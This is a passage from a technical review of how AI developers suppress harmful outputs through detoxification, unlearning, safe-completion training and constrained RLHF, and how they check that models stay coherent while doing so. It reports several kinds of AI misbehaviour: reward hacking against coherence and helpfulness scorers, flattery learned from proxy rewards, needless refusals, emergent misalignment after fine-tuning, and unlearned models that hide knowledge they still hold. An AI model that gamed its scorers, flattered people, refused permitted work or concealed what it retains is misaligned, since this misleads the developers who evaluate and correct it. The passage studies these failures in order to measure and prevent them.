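High perplexity can also wrongly suggest that text is incoherent. In *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022) added a component to GPT-2 that separates toxic from non-toxic text internally, and used it to make toxic tokens less likely. The new method's text had a perplexity of 159.66, which is 67% higher than the 95.58 of a rival method, DExperts. Plain GPT-2 scored 59.13. (The paper's text puts the gap with DExperts at 109%, but its table appears to give that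 figure as an increase over GPT-2.) Yet 45 crowd workers rated the new method's text as more fluent and more grammatical than DExperts' text, with no significant difference in coherence.

Toxic prompts help to explain the increase in perplexity, because a polite continuation of an insult is unexpected however well written it is. Kwak and colleagues attribute most of the increase to text that breaks with a toxic prompt to avoid toxicity. They also concede that such text can be incoherent, so some of the increase may reflect that incoherence. Perplexity alone can't distinguish incoherent text from a coherent break with the prompt, because suppressing toxicity is meant to make a model write text that was previously improbable for it.

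### Perplexity of existing text

Researchers can instead measure how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. They divide its perplexity on that text after suppression by its perplexity before. A ratio near 1 means the model predicts the text about as well as it used to.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, calculate this ratio on three kinds of text: material the model should forget, material from the same field that it should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. They applied representation misdirection to Llama 3.1 8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The ratio was about 10,000 on the hazardous text, 100 on the neighbouring text and 1.0 on the general text. A developer who checked only general text would have seen no damage. Another method, Obliviate, had ratios of 1.1, 1.1 and 1.7 in the same order, so it damaged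 the model more on general text than on the text it targeted.

This ratio doesn't use any of the model's replies. A rise on the forget set is compatible with successful unlearning, but it doesn't show whether the model now refuses, changes the subject or prints gibberish.

A small rise can also hide a drastic change in what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that sample a text, accept it with some probability, and try again if they reject it. Write $p(x)$ for the original probability of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens, $c(x)$ for the chance that the filter accepts it, and $Z$ for the average chance of acceptance. The filtered model produces $x$ with probability

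$$p_c(x)=\frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}.$$

$Z$ can't exceed 1. If every text has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of acceptance, then $p_c(x)\ge\varepsilon\,p(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the length gives

$$\text{increase in loss per token}\;\le\;\frac{-\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest chance that the filter accepts any single text, which can be far below the share of all texts it accepts. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $n=100$, the loss rises by at most 0.046 per token, and perplexity by less than 5%.

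A model's loss can rise very little even when a filter removes almost all texts on a subject. Welbl and colleagues imagine filtering a model's output with a classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. If half of the model's texts mention them, and the filter accepts 1% of those texts and all the others, only about 1% of the remaining output mentions female actors. With 100 tokens per text, the loss on such texts rises by just 0.039 per token.

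The same algebra applies to a damaged model that prints gibberish 99 times out of 100 and otherwise writes exactly as before. Every sensible text keeps at least 1% of its old probability, so the loss on a 100-token text again rises by at most 0.046 per token. The model is useless, but its perplexity on existing text looks almost normal.

Loss is better at detecting damage that can happen at any token. If a model has a 10% chance of inserting junk at each step, its loss on clean text rises by about 0.105 per token however long the text is. Welbl and colleagues therefore hold that a large increase in loss can reveal a problem, but a small one can't rule it out.

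### Counting repeated words

Repetition is easy to count. A common measure, distinct-$n$, divides the number of different $n$-word sequences in a text by the total number. A reply that consists of "always" repeated 100 times has a distinct-1 score of 0.01. Welbl and colleagues screened PPLM's text for repetition by discarding continuations whose distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores averaged below 0.5.

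The garbled reply about cleaning products, "the the mixer of of }} vlor seven seven", would pass that screen. Six of its nine items are different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. No pair or triple of adjacent items repeats, so the other two scores are 1 and the average is 0.89. A string of random words would score even higher. Long, sensible replies tend to score lower than short ones because common words recur, so comparisons are fair only between replies of similar length.

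The diversity score also depends on how the program splits the text, which may be why Llama 2's score rose when the model began to repeat "text" without spaces.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* measures repetition with the entropy of two- and three-word sequences. Entropy is zero if the whole text repeats a single sequence and highest if all the sequences are equally common, so random words score well. The measurement uses 500 ordinary instructions, so it would hardly change if the model repeated itself only on the subject it was trained to forget.

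In the same paper, the researchers trained models to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked them which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". One model wrote "in the" and then repeated "Answer". Another replied that the word has no double "l". A repetition count would catch the first reply but miss the second, which is fluent and relevant but wrong.

### Gibberish classifiers and judge models

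A gibberish classifier learns from examples of clean and garbled text, so it can recognise both loops and random symbols if its training data included them. Such classifiers usually take only the reply as input, so they would pass the baking tip from the first table, as well as a needless refusal.

An average classifier score hides how the individual scores are distributed. At a strength of 1.0, the answers in Tang and Khanna's experiment had an average probability of 0.585 of being clean text. That could mean about two in five answers were clearly garbled, or nearly all were doubtful. Reporting the share of answers below a stated score would distinguish the two cases.

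A language-model judge can assess a reply against both the question and a written definition. The yes-or-no gibberish prompt in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* can therefore catch nonsense that a word count might miss, but researchers have to measure correctness separately.

In *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025) study models that answer questions about images. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 10 for whether it is coherent, interpretable and well formed. A natural refusal can score highly, which is appropriate for questions about private information that the model should have forgotten, but a model that refused everything could also score well.

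Zeng and colleagues also average this score over the forget and retain sets. In one version of their benchmark, the forget set is 5% of the data. If the test questions follow the same proportions, a model that scores 0 on every forget-set item and 10 on everything else averages 9.5. Their main memory score, which subtracts memory of the forget set from memory of the retain set, doesn't reveal the problem either, because gibberish and a polite refusal both count as forgetting. Averaging the first score over the forget set alone would show the difference.

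Other studies use a scale from 0 to 100. In the prompt that *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces, 0 means "completely incoherent (nonsensical, irrelevant, incomprehensible)" and 100 means clear, relevant and well structured. Because a single score covers several faults, a clear reply on the wrong subject and a relevant reply in broken English might both get 40, although they need different fixes.

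The way researchers calculate the score can make it even harder to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, averages the scores among the judge's 20 most likely tokens, weighted by probability. If a judge puts equal probability on 0 and 100, the result is 50, the same as if it had put all its probability on that mediocre score.

### How well judges agree with people

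Human ratings are the natural standard for checking a judge, but people also disagree. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, raters' agreement about toxicity was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The instructions defined comprehensible text as understandable and free of contradictions or impossible descriptions such as "yellow sounds". The researchers still list partly comprehensible text among the cases raters found ambiguous.

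Raters can also judge only the text they see, which may be why their ratings of short passages barely reflected the damage from strict data filtering.

There is little direct evidence on how well model judges agree with people about coherence, but the CausalDetox experiments allow a rough comparison. Two of the researchers blindly rated the fluency of Llama's text at a mild steering setting. Their average score fell by 0.10 out of 2, as did GPT-4o-mini's score on the ParaDetox prompts, although the researchers gave higher marks throughout. The two sets of prompts may differ, and the comparison doesn't cover the strong settings at which the text became gibberish.

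*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports a less direct check. For each model it calls misaligned, the researchers read a sample of the replies with high misalignment scores and confirmed that most deserved them. This check covers only replies that the grader flagged as malicious, so it can't reveal sensible replies that the grader wrongly rejected as incoherent.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses two judges from different model families, which reduces the influence of any one developer's model, although both judges can still agree on a wrong answer.

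A coherence judge that agrees with human raters on ordinary text may become less accurate once a model's harmful output has been suppressed, as Perspective API did after filtering. The most useful human check would therefore include replies from the suppressed model, particularly those that score close to the judge's cut-off.

### General benchmarks and combined scores

Benchmarks of general knowledge can miss garbled writing after unlearning, as they did after steering. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of removing hazardous knowledge. When they used representation misdirection to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, the model's accuracy stayed at 61.15% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with few questions on cybersecurity. But the model's fluency on cybersecurity prompts, as rated by a judge model, fell from 1.27 to 0.68 out of 2.

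Ashuach and colleagues therefore combine five measurements. Write $U$ for accuracy on the hazardous questions, $R$ for accuracy on harmless questions in the same field, $M$ for accuracy on MMLU, $F$ for fluency and $C$ for how well the reply deals with the concept in the prompt. $F$ and $C$ run from 0 to 2, so multiplying them by 50 puts everything on a scale of 100. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

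$$\text{overall}=\frac{5}{\dfrac{1}{100-U}+\dfrac{1}{R}+\dfrac{1}{M}+\dfrac{1}{50F}+\dfrac{1}{50C}}.$$

A harmonic mean penalises a very low score on any one component. The model with a fluency of 0.68 gets 52.5 overall. If its fluency were close to zero, the overall score would be close to zero too, whereas an ordinary average would still be about 49.

However, the combined score can rise while the writing gets worse. When Ashuach and colleagues used their own method to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from the same model, the combined score rose from 56.60 to 60.10, but fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 68.29% to 30.93%, which counts as an improvement and outweighed the loss of fluency. Readers can see that loss only if the five component scores are reported as well.

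### Counting harm and coherence together

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Before suppression, 10 replies are harmful and 90 are coherent and safe. The table compares two possible results of suppression. All the harmful replies are coherent.

| | Before | Suppression with gibberish | Suppression without gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Coherent and safe replies | 90 | 54 | 94 |
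| Gibberish | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Harm rate | 10% | 6% | 6% |
| Harm among coherent replies | 10% | 10% | 6% |
| Coherent and safe | 90% | 54% | 94% |

The harm rate measures how often someone will receive a harmful reply. It falls from 10% to 6% in both cases, so people are exposed to harmful replies less often, even when gibberish causes the drop.

A different measure is the share of coherent replies that are harmful. In the gibberish case, this share stays at 10%, because 6 of the 60 coherent replies are harmful. The suppression removed 40% of the harmful replies and 40% of the safe ones, so it did no better than replacing 40% of all replies with gibberish at random.

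The share of replies that are both coherent and safe is the closest measure of how often someone will get a usable reply. It falls from 90% to 54% when optimising against harm produces gibberish, and rises to 94% when it doesn't. This share still includes needless refusals and irrelevant text if the coherence measure accepts them, so a study of a chat assistant should count those separately.

The share of coherent replies that are harmful can also fall without the model learning to answer hostile prompts safely. Suppose that half of the 100 prompts are hostile and that all 10 harmful replies answer hostile prompts. If suppression turns every reply to a hostile prompt into gibberish, none of the remaining 50 coherent replies is harmful, and the share drops to 0%. Comparing replies prompt by prompt, or reporting coherence separately for hostile and ordinary prompts, would reveal that the model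 now answers hostile prompts with gibberish.

### Coherence cut-offs in misalignment studies

Research on emergent misalignment often depends on such choices. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious replies to unrelated questions. The fine-tuning can also make replies less coherent, and judges may mistake the nonsense for malice.

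*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge looking for text that endorses harm may mark word salad as misaligned because such text doesn't refuse to endorse harm. Without a minimum coherence score, the measured misalignment rate would therefore rise as fluency fell. This error is the reverse of scoring gibberish as harmless, and it is a good reason to exclude incoherent replies.

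The studies differ in which replies they keep when they calculate a misalignment rate, as the table shows. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also removes replies that are off-task for a particular experiment, such as code in answer to a conversational question.

| Study | Coherence rule | Replies in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| *Position* | Score above 50 | Coherent replies |
| *Conditional misalignment* | Score above 50, or above 99 in one variant | Coherent, on-task replies with a numerical alignment score |
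| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Score above 50 | Coherent replies, without refusals for some behaviours |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Score of at least 50 | All replies for one rate, coherent replies for another |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Replace invalid replies with new samples | Valid replies |

Excluding incoherent replies from the denominator noticeably changes the misalignment rate. *Position* describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. Each model wrote 1,200 replies. For a model trained on aesthetic preferences, 918 replies were coherent, and 54 of those were misaligned. The reported rate is 5.88% of coherent replies, which would be 4.5% of all replies. Both figures are correct, but the first excludes the incoherent replies, nearly a quarter of the total.

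*Semantic Containment* presents its coherence cut-off of 50 as a way to exclude both gibberish and refusals that score low on alignment. But a clear, relevant refusal should score well above 50 for coherence, so the cut-off may not exclude it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* handles refusals more explicitly by reporting a refusal rate alongside each misalignment rate. It keeps refusals in the denominator when refusing is the desired behaviour, and removes them when the test needs an answer to compare with a reference.

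*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* steers a model towards misalignment at increasing strengths, and its results show why a single rate isn't enough. The share of all replies that were both coherent and misaligned rose at first, then fell at the highest strength. It fell because the coherent replies had largely disappeared, but a reader who saw only this rate might think the model was becoming safer. The paper makes the cause visible by also reporting the share of replies that were coherent and the misalignment rate among them. That last rate is unreliable when few coherent replies remain, since a single reply can change it substantially.

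In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers steered GPT-4o towards misalignment, and misaligned versions of it away from misalignment, using the strongest setting that kept incoherent replies at or below 10%. When choosing among versions of some models saved during training, they set stricter limits of 5% for off-topic or garbled replies, or 15% if refusals and satirical or absurd replies also counted. They reasoned that no developer would use a model whose replies were mostly incoherent or irrelevant.

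A cap on garbled replies makes it fairer to compare methods that damage text at different strengths. It still allows some damage, though, and a search for the strongest permitted setting may well end near the limit. A method that garbles 9% of replies and one that garbles none would both pass.

When calculating its misalignment score, the OpenAI study also replaces off-topic, garbled, refusing and satirical replies with new samples. This suits the researchers' purpose of measuring malice in the remaining replies, but it would hide the main damage from suppression in the invented example. If the program kept sampling until none of the 100 replies was gibberish, about 10 would be harmful and 90 safe, just as before suppression. The score would correctly show that the meaningful replies were no safer, but not that 40% of the replies first sampled were useless.

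## What keeps a model coherent while a behaviour is suppressed?

Developers can show a model what to write in place of the unwanted text, or reward it for being useful as well as harmless. They can also suppress the behaviour less strongly, or stop sooner. Each remedy has its own drawbacks, and several work better together.

### Giving the model something else to say

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* compares unlearning methods that only suppress an answer with methods that teach the model to refuse. When the researchers asked about an incident in a real singer's life, two of the suppressed models invented scandals and a third listed other celebrities and then repeated "2007". The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse, and that model replied that it could not verify the information. The researchers attribute the other replies to the fact that suppression alone does not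 control what the model writes instead.

Another test covered 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, counting a fact as known if any phrasing of the question drew it out. JensUn++ reduced the share of known facts from 100% to 0%, while accuracy on questions the model should still answer fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. Plain gradient ascent with a retain set (the examples to protect) left 4% of the facts known but lowered that accuracy to 45.2%. With an older retain set that never included the word "Challenger", accuracy fell to 23.8%. The choice of retain set mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

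A refusal can spread to questions that the model should answer. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say "I don't know" about 5% of the invented authors in TOFU. Its usefulness on other material fell from 75.9 to 0 out of 100, despite a KL penalty on the retain set. Adding a loss that made refusals less likely than the original answers on retain-set questions kept usefulness at 75.2, but the forgetting score fell from 70.2 to 60.9.

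A fixed refusal is also a poor substitute when part of the question has a safe answer, as are the random mismatched answers that Yao and colleagues used. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part. OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In one example, its o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound at a distance, but refused a slightly more suspiciously worded request for the same details.

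Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. It begins with fine-tuning on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless question, general guidance where details would be dangerous, and a refusal with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

$$r=h\times s.$$

Here $s$ is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of OpenAI's policy) to 1 (full compliance), and $h$ is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative.

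If the scores are multiplied, a reply can't earn a reward just by being harmless. Suppose the safe answer about cleaning products has $h=0.9$ and $s=1$, the garbled text has $h=0$ and $s=1$, and the harmful answer has $h=0.9$ and $s=0$. The safe answer earns 0.9 and the other two earn nothing. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the garbled text would earn 0.5, which is more than the harmful answer's 0.45 and over half of the safe answer's 0.95.

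Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion model that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scoring, because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety information scores 2. But human reviewers also found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

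GPT-5's unsafe replies tended to be less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training. In the controlled comparison, the method made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests, where a partial answer can give away more than a refusal does. The lowest helpfulness grade covered refusals and off-topic replies alike, so the experiment is better evidence that the method reduces evasion than that it reduces gibberish.

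Developers can improve a model's refusals without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by using steering to add explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Limiting harm instead of minimising it

Adding usefulness to the reward does not guarantee that a useful answer will score higher than gibberish. Suppose the reward is usefulness minus $\lambda$ times harm, where the useful answer has usefulness 1 and harm 0.10, and gibberish has 0 for both. Gibberish then scores 0 at any $\lambda$, while the useful answer scores 0.8 at $\lambda=2$ and −9 at $\lambda=100$. The two tie at $\lambda=10$, a threshold that a developer can't know in advance.

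Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, let the training process find the weight. Crowdworkers ranked replies for helpfulness and for harm separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second, together with labels for whether each reply was safe. Write $J_R$ for the average reward and $J_C$ for the amount by which the average cost exceeds a chosen limit. The goal is to maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C\le 0$, which the Lagrangian method turns into

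$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\bigr].$$

Training alternates between updating the model's weights $\theta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$. In the simplest version, each update adds a small multiple of $J_C$ to $\lambda$, but never lets it fall below zero. The multiplier therefore rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it meets the limit. If the limit in the example is an average harm of 0.15, a model that always gives the useful answer, with a harm of 0.10, already meets it. The multiplier then falls, and once it reaches zero, training no longer rewards reducing the harm from 0.10 to 0.

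Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the trained model would be expected to beat the original in about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. In the third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly improved helpfulness.

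They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

The limit applies to average harm, because the researchers found it too hard to enforce for every reply. In the example, a model could give the harmful answer (harm 0.95) about 6% of the time and still average 0.15. If people find the harmful answer more helpful, training will push the model towards that mixture.

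The method also depends on the cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that ranking two harmless replies forces one to look worse than the other. Five replies to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings can outweigh the labels. One reply to a novelist contained only the information that picking a lock takes a lockpick and a suggestion to call a locksmith, but the Safe RLHF cost model rated it as unsafe.

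Their replacement is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, combined with a fixed penalty that switches off below the limit:

$$\max_\theta\;\bigl[J_R(\theta)-\lambda\max(J_C(\theta),0)\bigr].$$

Here even $\lambda=100$ would not favour gibberish in the example, since the useful answer is under the limit and incurs no penalty. The researchers prove that if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, a weight of $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps the best model's average harm within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. But the labels count any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. A sentence naming the cleaning products that make toxic gas might well be labelled unsafe, and the model would then learn to withhold it.

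*Safety as a Budget* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, sets a second limit, with its own multiplier, on the rate of refusals. This directly discourages the evasive solution, but only if the scores are accurate in level as well as in ranking. One scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, enough to make a model that never refused appear to break a 10% limit. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0 although the model was refusing only 2% of harmless prompts, and harm on new prompts was 7.6%, little better than the 8.9% from ordinary GRPO.

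*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) limits the loss during unlearning, but only on the retain set, using a multiplier that adjusts to any violation of the limit. In the comparison in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, the model trained with this second method listed celebrities and repeated "2007" when asked about the singer.

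### Making the update weaker as it succeeds

Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength after the unwanted text has become vanishingly rare. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the bounded loss that Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed, removes this pressure gradually. They started from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and dropped the preferred reply. Let $r=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of an unwanted answer divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

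$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+r^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ controls how soon the pressure eases and is not the KL weight from earlier sections. As $r$ approaches zero, the loss approaches zero and can go no lower. The NPO gradient is the gradient ascent gradient multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}.$$

| Answer's probability relative to the start ($r$) | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
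|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000002 | 0.40 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 1 | about 0 | 0.02 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because $r$ reaches $10^{-20}$ in a 50-token answer once each token is about 40% as likely as before. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ approaches 1 for every $r$ and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

A simplified calculation shows how much this slows the collapse. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers $\ln r$ by 1, so that after $t$ steps $\ln r=-t$. If the step instead shrinks in proportion to $r^{\beta}$, then

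$$\frac{d\ln r}{dt}=-r^{\beta},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ln r=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+\beta t).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, $\ln r$ under NPO is about −46 after 1,000 steps and −69 after 10,000, whereas gradient ascent would have reached −1,000 and −10,000. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple two-class model whose forget examples overlap very little. The distance its weights move from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only to the logarithm of that number under NPO. NPO therefore still drifts, but much more slowly, and the proof doesn't cover a large network in which examples overlap a great deal.

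On TOFU, NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set could make a model forget half the authors in the dataset, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. Giving the retain set more weight initially improved both forgetting and usefulness. The researchers suspect that this preserved the sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. Raising the weight further, from 2 to 5, made forgetting worse.

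When asked about a removed author, the model typically answered with a fluent sentence that had the wrong details. The researchers wanted this, since a model that had never seen the author would also guess. If the question were about real people or chemicals, however, the same kind of answer would be a hallucination, which can be worse than gibberish.

### Removing the facts but keeping the grammar

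NPO still lowers the probability of a whole answer, including its ordinary words. Zare Zade and colleagues instead try to make a model lose the facts in an answer while keeping the words that hold the sentence together.

They change how the model's attention heads draw on earlier tokens. For each earlier token $i$, a head computes a relevance score $a_i$, and it turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The researchers divide the scores by a temperature $\tau$:

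$$\text{weight}_i=\frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/\tau}}.$$

If three tokens have attention scores of 4, 2 and 0, their attention weights are 87%, 12% and 2% at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2.3, the weights are 63%, 26% and 11%. The model still attends most to the same token, but less selectively.

Raising the temperature hurt the model's predictions of names and other factual tokens in the forget set far more than its predictions of words such as "is" and "the". This is probably because recalling a fact depends on a few particular words in the question, while grammar can rely on the general context. The researchers therefore used a copy of the model with flattened attention as a teacher. They trained the original model to match the teacher's token probabilities on the forget set, and protected its behaviour on the retain set as usual. The finished model runs at the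 normal temperature.

The table gives results for removing 5% of the authors in the TOFU dataset. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The first three methods and the combination in the last row included a KL penalty on the retain set.

| Method | Usefulness | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 20.1 | 5.4 |
| NPO | 57.7 | 73.4 |
| Attention smoothing | 74.2 | 77.8 |
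| Attention smoothing with refusal examples | 76.2 | 83.3 |

Gradient ascent looked perfect on the older TOFU forgetting scores even when the model only repeated "always". The new forgetting score is a harmonic mean that includes a measure of repetition, so a model can't do well by repeating itself. In a separate test about real people, gradient ascent with a KL penalty reproduced none of the removed answers, but its text had no variety and it scored 0 for forgetting.

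The last row combines refusal training with attention smoothing, and it scores better than smoothing alone on both measures. The refusal examples give the model a readable reply to produce, and the smoothing removes facts that refusal training alone leaves in the model.

Attention smoothing somewhat reduced the model's reasoning ability. In the test on real people, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.5% to 68.8% with the KL penalty, and to 63.9% when ordinary training on the retain set replaced the penalty. A model trained to say "I don't know" scored 74.5%. The paper also proves that some temperature removes the facts and preserves fluency, assuming that the facts fail at a lower temperature than the grammar does. The experiments support that assumption for these models, but it could fail for others.

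### Choosing the strength on held-out prompts

Every method here has a setting that can be pushed too far. Temperatures above 4 almost always produced gibberish, so Zare Zade and colleagues searched between 1 and 4 for the range in which the teacher lost the facts but still wrote coherently. They then picked the best value in that range, 2.3 for all the TOFU tasks. Results were stable between 2.0 and 2.8.

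Gradient ascent is more sensitive to when training stops. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed 1% of the authors, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. They found no pattern for predicting the right step for other data. A developer using such a method would have to generate replies and check them after every few steps.

A sensible rule is to set a minimum for coherence and choose the least harmful setting that meets it. The CausalDetox results for Llama show why the prompts used for that choice need to be varied. With a minimum average fluency of 1.2 out of 2, the least toxic setting on the ParaDetox prompts is 18 heads at strength 10, which has a fluency of 1.24. On the Implicit Hate prompts, the same setting scores 0.77. Requiring 1.2 on both collections leads to 72 heads at strength 5, where toxicity on ParaDetox is slightly higher (0.323 instead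 of 0.298) but the text stays readable on Implicit Hate.

Measuring harm also requires new prompts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports that a model trained with NPO on the older dataset appeared to retain only 16% of the facts when tested with that dataset's own questions. Tested with the paper's wider set of phrasings, it retained 96%. Using the first figure to decide when to stop training would have ended it far too early.

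Sometimes no setting suppresses the behaviour enough while keeping the model coherent. For example, a developer who had to bring average toxicity on ParaDetox below 0.2 would have found only settings that produce gibberish, and would need another method, such as selective steering.

### What a coherence score can miss

Once a coherence score becomes part of the reward, training can exploit it like any other proxy. The repetition measure in the new TOFU score, for example, would give full marks to a string of random, non-repeating words. Judge models are harder to exploit, but the search by Zhang, Huo and colleagues found gibberish that leading reward models scored above GPT-5's answers. Safe-completion training also relies on a model to score helpfulness. If that model overrated lists of alternatives, the policy could learn to attach one to every refusal, much as Anthropic's assistants learned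 to tell people they were valued. Developers can keep one coherence measure out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop training. Repeatedly selecting the best of many runs by that measure still optimises for it somewhat, but far less than training on it would.

Fluent replies can also hide knowledge that the model still has. Li and colleagues found that a model trained with NPO could pass the usual tests while rephrasing the answer it was supposed to have lost. They therefore have a judge score each reply separately for how natural it is and how much it differs from the original. Their remedy lowers the probability of the model's own most confident alternatives as well, either token by token or as complete sampled answers, which leaves fewer closely related replies to replace the original.

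Changing the question can also reveal hidden knowledge. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, a model gave only 4% of the facts when asked directly after representation misdirection with the older dataset. When given a fact and asked which event it belonged to, the model still answered correctly every time.

Further training can bring back knowledge even when no question reveals it. Tang and Khanna retrained a model after unlearning with SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, and 32 training steps closed more than half of the gap between it and the model before unlearning. This matters most when developers release a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain it. If people can use a model only through a chat window, suppressing the answer may be enough, provided it stays suppressed however they ask.
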